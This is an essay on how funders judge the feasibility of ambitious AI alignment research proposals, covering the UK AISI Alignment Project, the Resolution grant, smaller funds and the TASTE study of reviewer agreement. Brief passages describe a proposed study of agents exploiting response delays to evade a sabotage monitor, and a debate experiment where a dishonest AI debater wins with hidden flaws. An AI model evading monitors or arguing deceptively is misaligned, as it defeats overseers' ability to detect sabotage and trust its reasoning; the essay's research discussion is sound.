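# Judging the feasibility of ambitious AI alignment research proposals

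## What it means for an alignment proposal to be feasible

The feasibility of an alignment proposal is the chance that the project reaches its stated result with the team, money and time proposed. AI alignment research studies how to build and run AI systems so that they follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, a guide for applicants to a British government funding programme, sets the field two questions: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions, even when the systems may attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Researchers outside the AI companies depend largely on grants to work on such questions. Before anyone has done the work, a funder has to judge both how much the result would matter and how feasible the project is.

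### What funders receive

The smallest proposals would take someone a few months. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs a four-month fellowship in experimental safety research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had a language model write new proposals modelled on ones from that fellowship. One of the new proposals concerns AI agents that work under a monitor, a program that watches them for sabotage. These agents can notice things that people testing the monitor usually ignore, such as small delays in the responses the agents get. The project would measure how much more often attacks succeed when the attacker has this information. A competent team would very likely be able to produce that measurement.

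Other projects start from theory and have more left to prove. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, whose grant appears in the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, are working on a method of training AI models that should produce outcomes with a known probability distribution. They have to show that the method works at a meaningful scale, and then that predictable training lets people steer a model towards aligned behaviour. The largest requests are for funding to found an institution. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), from a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited applications for quick grants to cover computing costs, single projects lasting six months to two years, and new research organisations.

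An ambitious proposal here means one with a low chance of full success, a large payoff if it succeeds, and few earlier results to judge it by. Size is a poor guide to ambition, since an institute that runs well-understood tests on new models may cost millions and carry little risk, while a theorist working alone can be very ambitious. Open Philanthropy's call included a category for the most ambitious proposals, "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", on the reasoning that the approaches now under discussion may all fall short for systems far more capable than people.

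### From call to decision

Public funders mostly follow the same sequence. The funder publishes a call and researchers apply. According to *After submission*, the University of Leeds' guide for its own applicants, office staff first check the paperwork. A programme manager then checks that the proposal fits the scheme and picks expert reviewers, who score it against the criteria and give an overall score. Applicants can often respond to the reviews. At EPSRC, the British funder of engineering and physical sciences, a panel then ranks proposals using the written reviews and the applicants' replies, and its members may not review the proposals afresh (*What happens after you submit your proposal*). UKRI (2021), the umbrella body for Britain's research councils, explains that a reviewer normally judges one application on its own, whereas a panel assesses applications collectively.

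Philanthropic funders use a shorter review process. Open Philanthropy asked for a 300-word expression of interest, invited fuller plans from the applicants it liked, and expected to decide on small grants after one short video call. In this process, the programme manager can make most of the judgements that a panel makes elsewhere.

In single-blind review, reviewers can see the applicants' names, but applicants cannot see the reviewers' names. In anonymised review, reviewers cannot see the applicants' names, and people call it double-blind when applicants cannot see the reviewers' names either. Boston College's *Standards Established for Peer-Review Terminology* cites a 2020 study which found that the older term "double-blind" had no widely accepted definition, and that authors who used it often failed to say whose identity was hidden from whom. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review*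 (2023), an American national standard written for journals, was meant to end this confusion.

A funder's criteria can effectively rule out anonymous review. *Research grant*, from Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC), lists the approach as one criterion and the capability of the applicants and their team to deliver as another. Reviewers can hardly score the second without knowing who the applicants are.

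### Three ways to fail

Feasibility is easier to think about when split into three risks, and the medical funder's two criteria come close to this split. Method risk is the risk that the proposed approach cannot solve the problem, whoever tries it. Execution risk is the risk that this team fails to carry out an approach that could have worked. Timing risk is the risk that the result comes too late, or that AI progress makes it unnecessary before then.

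Suppose a reviewer gives a theory programme a 0.2 chance that its method can work. If the method can work, the team has a 0.6 chance of carrying it out, and if the team does so, the result has a 0.5 chance of arriving in time. Then

feasibility = 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%.

The reviewer should estimate each probability assuming that the earlier conditions hold, or the product will be wrong. For example, a method that only just works will probably take longer, so the reviewer should estimate the timing for projects whose method has worked, not for projects in general.

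Now put the same three numbers in a different order.

| Proposal | Method can work | Team carries it out | Result arrives in time | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6% |

A reviewer who gives one overall score for feasibility will rate these proposals the same, and the funder won't know what each one needs. Proposal A needs a cheap test of its central idea before anybody hires staff. Proposal B has a decent idea and the wrong team, which a funder can sometimes fix by finding the applicants a collaborator. Proposal C may be worth funding only if more money would make it faster. The proposals also differ in how much researchers would learn if they failed. If a capable team tries method A properly and it doesn't work, other researchers learn not to pursue it, whereas if B fails because of poor execution, they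 learn almost nothing about the idea.

The split also matters to a funder with several grants to give. Backing three separate teams on method A raises the chance that at least one of them carries it out from 0.6 to about 0.94, but all three still depend on the same 0.2, and the chance of a timely success only reaches about 9%. Three unrelated methods with the same odds would give about 16%. (Both sums assume that the teams succeed or fail independently, and that the timing is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them.)

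An applicant's track record of papers, software and finished projects bears most directly on execution. It may also help a reviewer judge timing, since some people finish when they said they would, but a reviewer can't use it to predict how fast AI will move in the meantime. Its bearing on method risk is less clear. Earlier results with the same method are evidence, though a reviewer could weigh them without knowing who produced them. Beyond those results, the track record helps in judging method risk only if people who chose good problems before tend to choose them again.

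This means that, through execution, a team's record can make a proposal like A infeasible much more easily than it can make it feasible. Certainty that the team will deliver raises A's feasibility only from 6% to 10%, while certainty that it won't lowers it to zero.

### Why alignment is a hard case

A reviewer in an older field can judge a proposal's chances partly by how similar projects turned out, but alignment has few such projects. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls alignment a young field without many examples of good work or many experts who could give feedback. He was worried about training AI systems to do the research, but the same shortage makes it hard for a grant reviewer to estimate a base rate.

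A deeper problem is that researchers cannot directly observe whether an AI is aligned. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus, are still easy to judge. The hard cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and they argue that alignment has many of these. They reason that nobody can safely put a very capable AI in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what it does, so researchers study stand-ins such as tests of honesty, readings of a model's internal activity, and small models deliberately made misaligned. Researchers must then judge what the results imply for the real system, because no experiment settles that question.

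Other sciences have recovered from many bad judgements because later experiments corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through. Physicists gave it up only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. In alignment, the experiment that exposes a mistake might be the release of a dangerous system. For now, researchers can reliably test their solutions only on models less capable than people, and a technique that works on them may fail on stronger models.

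The paper is mainly about AI agents that do alignment research, and its authors work at the institute that runs the British programme. But they make these points about human researchers as well, and their list of hard-to-judge tasks includes deciding which research directions deserve resources, which is a grantmaker's job. They also give the example of ten papers that reach the same reassuring conclusion but all rest on one unproven assumption about how AI models behave. Those papers are worth far less than ten independent results, and a reviewer who estimates method risk from a stack of supporting papers can mistakenly count papers that share an assumption as independent evidence.

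Some writers think the difficulty of judging alignment research is overstated. The essay *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that only the end goal, whether people can safely build superintelligent AI, is unusually hard to verify. According to the essay, it is no harder than in other fields to judge whether a paper is technically correct, whether others will build on it, or whether a tool works under its stated assumptions. Research in those fields also takes years to show its value. Carlsmith agrees with much of this. He regards a good deal of experimental alignment work as normal science, which people have a decent record of evaluating, and reserves his pessimism for conceptual work that neither experiment nor formal proof can check.

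Both sides can be right, because they have different proposals in mind. Feasibility is about whether a project can achieve its stated result. For the four-month project on monitors, that result is a measurement, and a reviewer can estimate the chance of getting it much as in any laboratory science, though it is less clear what the measurement will be worth. For a moonshot, the stated result is the unverifiable end goal itself, a method that aligns superintelligent systems, so all the difficulty that Bowkis and colleagues describe becomes part of the method risk. The difficulty also affects timing. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* notes that the worlds in which this research matters will be ones that AI development has already radically transformed, so an applicant has to aim at systems that do not exist yet.

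The small size of the AI safety community can also affect how reviewers judge feasibility. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes funders and researchers who share offices, friends and former employers, many of them in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told the magazine that a stranger has to be vetted and that someone he already knows is "just so much easier". Knowing an applicant can be real evidence about whether they can carry out the work, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the method can work. A reviewer who likes and trusts an applicant may not separate these questions.

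### Who can judge an ambitious proposal

On LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, the interpretability researcher Dan Braun complained that jobs and funding both pull people away from ambitious problems. He added that proposals without good short-term milestones are very hard to evaluate. One commenter replied that ambitious proposals are often illegible, meaning most readers cannot tell from the text whether the idea has a chance, and that "only a few dozen humans" are equipped to evaluate them seriously. According to the commenter, those few tend to have strong opinions that count against other people's ideas, and would rather do their own research. The commenter's list of people to trust with evaluating proposals had between 10 and 20 names.

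This estimate is an impression, not a count. The commenter was 80% confident in it and admitted to never having been present for a funding decision on work outside the mainstream. Braun wrote that, in his experience, leading interpretability researchers are asked to look at far fewer proposals than they could handle, which suggests that funders cause part of the shortage. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, a funder must choose between generalists who cannot assess the method and specialists who may be committed to a rival one. Baig and colleagues found that experienced safety researchers often disagree even about much more modest proposals.

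Another commenter in the thread was less troubled, saying that money for ambitious research exists and that the bar is higher, "and that seems reasonable", because good ambitious work is harder to do than good modest work and the people who attempt it tend to have less experience. A third thought the forum's readers were already too credulous about bold new directions. Open Philanthropy's call similarly announced a high bar for moonshots and encouraged applicants with a choice of topics to pick something else.

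A higher bar is easier to defend when it applies to the quality of the argument than when it applies to the probability of success. Suppose success in proposal A, which has a 6% chance, would be worth 20 times as much as success in a safe project with a 60% chance. In expectation A is worth twice as much (1.2 against 0.6), yet any funder who demands a high probability of success will reject it, along with every other ambitious proposal. But if the true chance that A's method can work is 0.05 and not 0.2, A's feasibility drops to 1.5% and the safe project is worth twice as much in expectation. With so few earlier results to go on, a reviewer could easily be wrong by that much, so it makes sense to ask the applicant for better reasons. Someone on the panel must then be able to follow those reasons, and if the commenter's estimate of a few dozen such people is roughly right, most panels will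 not have one.

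## How alignment funders decide at present

A funder with too few reviewers who can follow an ambitious argument can still help the applicant make it clearer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this in the Alignment Project, the programme that funded Silverstein and Ganguli, by assigning an expert to each shortlisted team for several weeks before a panel sees the proposal. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, agreed its largest grant for technical AI safety within six weeks of first speaking with the applicant. Smaller funds often leave most of the judgement to one or two managers.

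### The Alignment Project

UK AISI opened the programme in July 2025, using its own money and contributions from other governments, companies and philanthropies. Applicants first submit an expression of interest, a short form that reviewers use to decide who may write a full proposal. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first give their name, role and organisation, and a link to an academic or LinkedIn profile. They then list their collaborators, with affiliations, and the team's five most relevant earlier outputs, such as papers, patents or products. Next, they write up to 500 words on the problem and how to solve it, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. Anyone who reads the form in order therefore learns who the applicants are before learning what they propose. The form has no space for referees.

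Reviewers judge the form on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether the work will produce clear, usable outputs) and the team's capacity to deliver. For feasibility, they look for clear objectives and methods, a realistic plan for the time and money requested, and some thought about what could go wrong. Capacity covers the team's expertise, experience and track record. This roughly separates method risk from execution risk. None of the criteria covers AI progress, though new models could make a project's result useless before the team finishes a realistic 18-month plan.

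UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* states that an application must pass all five criteria, so a brilliant idea cannot make up for an unproven team. This rule is harder on ambitious proposals if reviewers pass only projects that will probably work than if they pass any project with a coherent plan to test whether its method works. The published wording allows either reading. UK AISI did tell applicants that it had no preference between immediate impact and longer-term, transformative effects.

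The guidance welcomes people who are "just beginning to explore" alignment, and the programme set out to attract researchers who had never considered the subject. But when asked whether career changers could apply, UK AISI answered that evidence of having delivered work in the field was important and that approval was less likely without it. A mathematician with twenty good papers but none on AI might pass or fail, depending on how the reviewer interprets "the field". The lead applicant also needs an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant, which rules out most PhD students from that role. Independent researchers may apply, and UK AISI may match them with an organisation that can receive the money.

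The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Only about one in eight applicants made the shortlist, so most of the selection relied on the initial form, which contained a profile, a list of outputs and 1,200 words. Applications closed on 10 September 2025 and results were due a week later, but reading 800 forms at fifteen minutes each takes 200 hours. Reviewers in that much of a hurry will rely on what they can take in quickly, and they can recognise a famous university or a familiar name much faster than they can absorb an unfamiliar argument about learning theory.

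The experts who review the forms are called research sponsors, and each shortlisted team then works with one for three or four weeks. The sponsor advises on scope, methods, risks and budget, and checks the full application before the team submits it. A separate panel assesses the application, and a selection board makes the decision. Other funders in the coalition may also score applications by their own criteria. UK AISI keeps sponsors off the panel to avoid what it calls advocacy bias, the tendency to argue for a proposal one has helped to write. This is sensible, but it covers only the final choice of 60 from 101, since sponsors had already helped to make the much larger earlier cut.

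A sponsor's help should also make the proposal's method easier to judge, because someone who knows the field has made the applicants explain it properly. But the plan and budget become weaker evidence of the team's competence, since the sponsor may have fixed problems that would have shown that the team was disorganised. This gives the panel more reason to look at the team's track record.

Unsuccessful applicants receive no individual feedback, so about 700 teams in the first round never learned whether reviewers had doubted their idea or the team itself. That would have been useful to know before applying again.

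The institute pays successful teams monthly in arrears, after they report on milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. If a team cannot finish, a formal review follows, and the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back unless there are valid reasons. These terms limit how much a funder can lose to poor execution. They also mean that somebody else must pay the salaries first, which a university can do more easily than a two-person nonprofit.

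The programme started with about £15 million and grew to £27 million as more partners joined. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million of this, arguing that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that some ideas are better pursued outside the leading companies. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and averaged £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects.

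When the institute announced the awards, it expected to open another round in the summer of 2026, but it did not. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. There is therefore no second round to compare with the first, and it is too early to tell whether the 60 awards were good choices, because the recommended project length is up to two years.

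### The Resolution grant

Some of the people who ran the Alignment Project have since become grantees. In June 2026 members of UK AISI's alignment team joined Timaeus, a research group that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn, and founded a nonprofit, first named Sequent and then Resolution. Its chief scientist is Geoffrey Irving, who held the same post at UK AISI. A month later Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, more than four times the value of the entire Alignment Project.

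Of this, $108 million is fixed, including a small budget for Resolution to make its own grants. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. UK AISI's timetable allowed eight to ten weeks between the application deadline and a decision on grants that were mostly below £1 million.

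Both conditions on the $52 million concern the means of carrying out the work. As Resolution describes them, neither depends on a research result, so the grant protects the funder if the organisation doesn't get built, but not if its method cannot work. A fair argument for this is that theory can take years to pay off, and a condition tied to early results might push researchers towards problems they already know how to solve.

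The method risk is large. Resolution's founders explain in *Sequent* that they want principled reasons to expect that a model which behaves well under testing will also behave well where nobody can test it. One kind of reason is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. Mathematicians have such proofs for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to produce one for them. It hopes instead to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then move real training closer to those assumptions. The founders say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed.

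Their answer is to pursue many approaches at once, hoping that partial success in one will fill a gap in another. Debate, for example, is a training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge rewards the more convincing one. Game theory may show that the best strategy in debate is safe, but this doesn't help if training never leads the models to that strategy. Learning theory could help show whether it does. The founders also point out that if superintelligence is only a few years away, separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months would do so very few times before it arrives.

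Spreading money over several methods raises the chance that one works, as the calculation for proposal A showed, but that calculation assumed that the methods fail independently. Resolution's approaches will share managers and recruits and rely on AI systems for much of the research, so one mistake could damage several of them. The founders are not confident that automated research will work in time. It is hard to say whether closer contact between the teams makes up for this shared risk, and a funder could reasonably have preferred four grants of $40 million.

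How feasible the project looks also depends on which result it is judged by. Resolution will use the grant to speed up alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard, and the second is much easier. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI, Irving described a result between these two. If things go well, he expects to show by proof or small experiment that some obstacle stops one training algorithm but not another, and to advise the AI companies accordingly.

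He described one such obstacle. In experiments at OpenAI, the researcher Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument whose flaw neither side could find. Researchers still have no good solution, according to Irving, and nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that the companies' methods for having AI systems supervise one another will work. Other specialists could check a solution to a problem like this, but not whether the whole programme will succeed.

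The founders openly cite Irving's early role in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train models on people's ratings, and the tenured mathematics post that Daniel Murfet gave up to direct research at Timaeus. They present these facts chiefly as reasons why good theorists will want to join. A reputation that attracts staff improves execution directly, so it matters even to a funder who doesn't count it as evidence for the proposed method.

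Resolution had planned to raise between $100 million and $150 million at first, so Coefficient Giving's grant exceeded the top of that range. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The public case for the grant comes mostly from Resolution itself, and outsiders cannot tell from it how likely Coefficient Giving thought the methods were to work, or how much it based its decision on confidence in the people.

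Resolution raised one objection to its own plans, which is that the field is short of experienced researchers who could found new groups, and a well-paid organisation of 40 to 80 people will compete for them. Resolution doesn't currently plan to take on people who still need much mentoring, so it may also leave fewer openings for beginners. Funders would most want specialists in alignment theory as reviewers, but the more of them one grantee employs, the fewer can review its next application without a conflict of interest.

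Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. This puts researchers its staff have never heard of at a disadvantage, however good their ideas. Coefficient Giving also runs open calls, and the latest, *Project Tailwind* (September 2026), invites founders to start ambitious AI safety projects.

### What smaller funds ask about applicants

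For years the Long-Term Future Fund was where individuals with unusual ideas applied. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* describes it as one of the first funders to give small grants to individuals, and the only one that would consider any project at any time. One manager took charge of each application, weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could add scores. The fund approved a grant if the average score was above a threshold, which for a long time was between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9.

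A single score like this does not distinguish between the separate risks, and averaging creates another problem for ambitious proposals. Suppose three managers score a bold idea 5, 4 and -1, and a modest one 3, 3 and 3. The bold idea averages 2.7 and the modest one 3.0. Both would have passed the older threshold, but only the modest idea is funded under the higher one, even though two of the three managers preferred the bold idea. Raising the threshold when money is short therefore does the most harm to proposals that divide opinion.

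Track record and references mattered most where the risk was in execution. Some projects were worth funding only if done exceptionally well, and the fund could turn these down when the applicant had no record in the area and no referee whose judgment of people the manager trusted. It was more generous to newcomers who wanted to try alignment research. With a physicist, a manager might consider the quality of their earlier work by the standards of physics, their credentials and references, and whether the proposal made sense, and then talk to them. A small grant could show whether the person was suited to the field, and if they were, the fund had helped to start a career. That is a good reason to pay for a few months of someone's time, but it is little evidence that the project will succeed.

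The fund is now closing. EA Funds is replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund, which starts with about $1 million and promises to take applications at any time, answer quickly and publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI systems, assesses proposals on impact, feasibility, neglectedness, risk of doing harm, and cost-effectiveness. Under feasibility, its *Assessment Criteria* covers both whether the problem is tractable in general and whether this team can carry out the project. This recombines method risk and execution risk but keeps feasibility separate from impact, unlike the Long-Term Future Fund's single score. The neglectedness criterion is closer to timing risk than anything in UK AISI's list, because reviewers must judge how likely very similar work is to happen soon anyway. The criteria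 don't specify what counts as evidence of a team's ability. In the early-career track, reviewers also consider how far the grant would advance a promising researcher, which resembles the Long-Term Future Fund's idea of investing in a person.

ARM Fund, which supports work to reduce risks from AI, lists track record and theory of change among its criteria in *Our grantmaking process*. A theory of change is the applicant's account of how the work would make AI safer. The fund's managers disagree about which dangers matter most and when they might arrive, and they will still support a project with a vague theory of change if they think the project is good enough.

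FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give away, relies most on trusted references. It explains in *Grantmaking* that it can consider only researchers nominated by experts, because it has limited capacity to evaluate proposals, though it plans to open public calls. Nomination saves a great deal of reading, but it excludes good researchers whom no nominator knows, and the funder never learns about them.

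### One reviewer and a renewal

Open Philanthropy once explained publicly how much a single reviewer had changed its mind about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that worked on mathematical problems it thought relevant to controlling very capable AI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and several outside academics to read a selection of MIRI's papers. These reviewers were mostly unimpressed. Open Philanthropy summarized its advisers' view by comparing the work to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. It still gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, but stated strong reservations about the research.

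In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It gave two reasons. First, it had by then made many other grants in AI safety, so a larger grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach. Second, it had received a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety who, Open Philanthropy stressed, was regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy's advisers were on balance still sceptical, but the review made it more confident that MIRI's work had at least a small but real chance of being extremely valuable.

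This is a defensible way to reason about an ambitious proposal, because one competent person who understands an unusual idea may know more about it than several who do not. Averaging the reviews would have obscured that person's opinion. But a funder who acts on the most enthusiastic review has to account for how many reviews it collected. If each of ten reviewers independently has a 10% chance of being far too impressed by a worthless paper, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will be. It would also have been better to know what the reviewer saw in the work. Open Philanthropy's readers learned how eminent the reviewer was but not the person's name, and eminence is a credential signal, in this case about the reviewer rather than the applicant.

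### Rubrics, networks and speed

Applicants rejected by the large AI safety funders complain that these funders have no written rubric setting out in advance how many points a proposal earns on each criterion. The funders publish lists of things they consider, including track record, but not how they weigh them, and they may explain a rejection in a few general sentences or not at all. The complaint has come mostly from policy groups that had lost money because of these decisions, but it applies equally to research grants. If staff never write down how a proposal did on each criterion, they cannot easily check whether they are following their own priorities or just funding people and topics they feel comfortable with.

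The critics add that most of the staff learned grantmaking inside effective altruism, the movement that provides much of AI safety's funding, and that hardly any have made grants for an older foundation. Many have been researchers themselves and know the researchers who apply, which is consistent with Transformer's description of funders and researchers who share offices and friends. These ties strengthen the case for rubrics, because a reviewer who knows the applicant has more need of a form with a separate section on the method.

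The critics point to American public funding for homelessness services as a model. Independent judges score each application on a published scale, partly for results such as how many clients a programme has enrolled in health insurance, and the ranking is public. The critics would let funders overrule the scores as long as someone writes down why. One grantmaker objected that applicants would do whatever raised their scores, such as holding hundreds of useless meetings if meetings counted. The critics replied that a funder can also score the quality of the meetings.

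That reply works better for shelters than for alignment. Shelter beds are easy to count and obviously useful, but a scale that gave points for papers or citations would favour a safe series of experiments over almost any attempt at a new theory. A funder could instead use a rubric in which each reviewer writes down separate probabilities for the method, the team and the timing, with a sentence of reasons for each, before giving an overall view. This would take a few minutes per proposal and give rejected applicants something to learn from. UK AISI's five criteria are a partial version of this, but rejected applicants received no feedback. A written criterion that rewards track record can also favour well-connected people as reliably as an unwritten one.

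The strongest argument for discretion is that it lets people act quickly on things only they know. Manifund, a nonprofit, runs a regranting programme that gives individuals budgets to grant on their own judgement. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that any professional grantmaker sees only part of the field, so many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. It also argues that giving more people budgets is easier than hiring and training staff for a large foundation.

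Some of its examples would have struggled in a formal process. One regrantor met Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who was unsure whether to ask for money, and paid him $7,200 for five weeks of his time. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher, received $25,000, produced software now widely used to study the insides of AI models, and went on to lead a team at UK AISI. A PhD student and an undergraduate received $190,000 and used it to build a standard test of models' dangerous knowledge. Neither could have led an application to the Alignment Project without being employed by a university.

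Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, which later became part of Resolution. Four regrantors gave Timaeus its first funding, $143,000, in August 2023. Manifund treats grants like shares in a start-up and estimates that this stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting altogether. That value comes from Coefficient Giving's decision to give Resolution $160 million, not from anything Resolution has discovered with the money. The estimate therefore shows only that the regrantors spotted a group which a much larger funder would later want to back. It would be the same whether they recognised good research early or shared Coefficient Giving's tastes and trusted the same people.

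Manifund was also raising money when it published these cases, which it chose as its greatest successes, partly from a ranking by an AI model. But it keeps a public record of every regrant, so anyone judging how well its regrantors choose can count the failures too.

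## How far expert reviewers agree about the same proposal

If two competent reviewers would score the same proposal very differently, the applicant's chances depend on which of them reads it. This matters most at funds where a single manager or regrantor decides, but it affects panels too. Inter-rater agreement measures how often independent reviewers reach the same judgement about a proposal, or how close their judgements are. Reviewers who agree may all be wrong, but if they disagree about whether a method can work, at least one of them must be wrong.

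### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The most direct evidence on reviewer agreement in AI safety comes from the TASTE study, which Baig and colleagues published in August 2026. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge 135 of their AI-written proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Because the proposals had no applicants, reputation could not affect the scores.

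Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The two pairs never discussed the proposals with each other, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against the other's.

Working alone, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher had discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence. It was 68% in those cases, which made up fewer than one in five of the comparisons after discussion. Strongly confident researchers had already agreed with others 59% of the time before discussion, and with only about 60 or 70 comparisons in each group, the rise to 68% could be due to chance.

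To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They also capped how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers' scores favored the same proposal in 77% of them. That percentage depends a good deal on which pairs are included. Four proposals appear ten times each, and without them agreement falls to about 70%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences.

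A funder can't filter like this, because it has to decide on every application, including those no reviewer feels sure about. The 53% is therefore more useful to a funder than the 77%, though it may be too pessimistic for real applications. One model wrote all the proposals by the same procedure, and 72% of the scores were 2 or 3. Reviewers find it harder to rank similar proposals, and real applications probably differ more.

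The researchers also worked fast. A LessWrong commenter calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion in that time. That is a fair criticism of TASTE as a measure of experts' best judgment, but it matters less for predicting what happens when a few people have to read hundreds of short forms in a week.

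All the proposals in TASTE were for experiments that two fellows might run in four months, so it gives no direct evidence about theory programmes or new institutes. Agreement on those could well be lower still, because reviewers have fewer earlier results to go on and their intuitive judgements can differ more.

### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The most common cause, at 23%, was different empirical expectations, for instance about how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Confusing text caused 6%, and uncertainty about how closely a proposal had to answer its question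 caused 5%. The rest had other causes.

About a third of the disagreements were therefore mistakes or gaps in knowledge, which a clearer proposal or a second reading could often fix. Differences in empirical expectations are harder to resolve. Most concern method risk, and in many cases nobody will know who was right until someone has done the work. Differences in weighting can remain even when reviewers agree on the facts. Two reviewers who both give a project a 10% chance of success may still score it 2 and 4 because one cares more about a large potential benefit. A funder can remove much of this disagreement by asking reviewers to estimate the probability and the benefit separately, then setting the weights itself.

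TASTE also suggests that a general score should not be read as a measure of feasibility. Baig and colleagues asked several AI models which proposal in each pair was more tractable, meaning that a competent team of two was more likely to finish it within the fellowship's limits. The expert reviewers tended to prefer the proposals that the models considered less tractable. The paper is inconsistent about the strength of this tendency, with a correlation of roughly −0.2 in the text but values between −0.29 and −0.42 in the chart. The reviewers also tended to prefer proposals that the models rated as more novel.

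The reviewers were told that an idea didn't have to fit the four months perfectly, since somebody would adjust its scope later, so they had little reason to reward a project for being easy to finish. Their scores therefore don't mean that safety researchers dislike projects that will work. But a funder that asked reviewers the same general question and treated a high score as a sign of feasibility could be badly misled.

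### AI models as judges

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models as reviewers on the 92 pairs, all from before August 2026. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. With so few pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and improved when it reasoned for longer.

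The models gave too much credit to proposals for answering the research question closely, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right only 31% of the time on pairs of proposals that answered the same question when it could see that question, against 69% on pairs that answered different questions. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. In a funding round, a model with this bias would favour applicants who repeat the wording of the call.

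The comparison with human experts is not entirely fair to the models, because the human preferences came from people who had talked to a partner and felt sure afterwards, while the models had no discussion. When a critic raised this on LessWrong, Baig and colleagues accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The low score also doesn't show that the models' choices were worse for AI safety, since the test measures only how well they match the researchers' taste.

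Baig and colleagues had earlier tried the reverse experiment, with AI models as applicants. In December 2025 they entered two AI-written proposals, chosen from a batch of 40, in a real selection round for the Anthropic fellowship without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that a model had written either. Two proposals are too few to show how good AI-written proposals usually are. If selectors can't recognise AI-written proposals, a fluent and well-organised proposal is weaker evidence than it used to be that the applicant understands the subject.

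### Grant panels and conference committees

Low agreement also occurs outside AI safety. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, re-created the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They gave 25 real applications to 43 reviewers and found that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the research. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that each reviewer scored consistently, but that reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score, so two people could list the same faults and still disagree about whether to fund the work.

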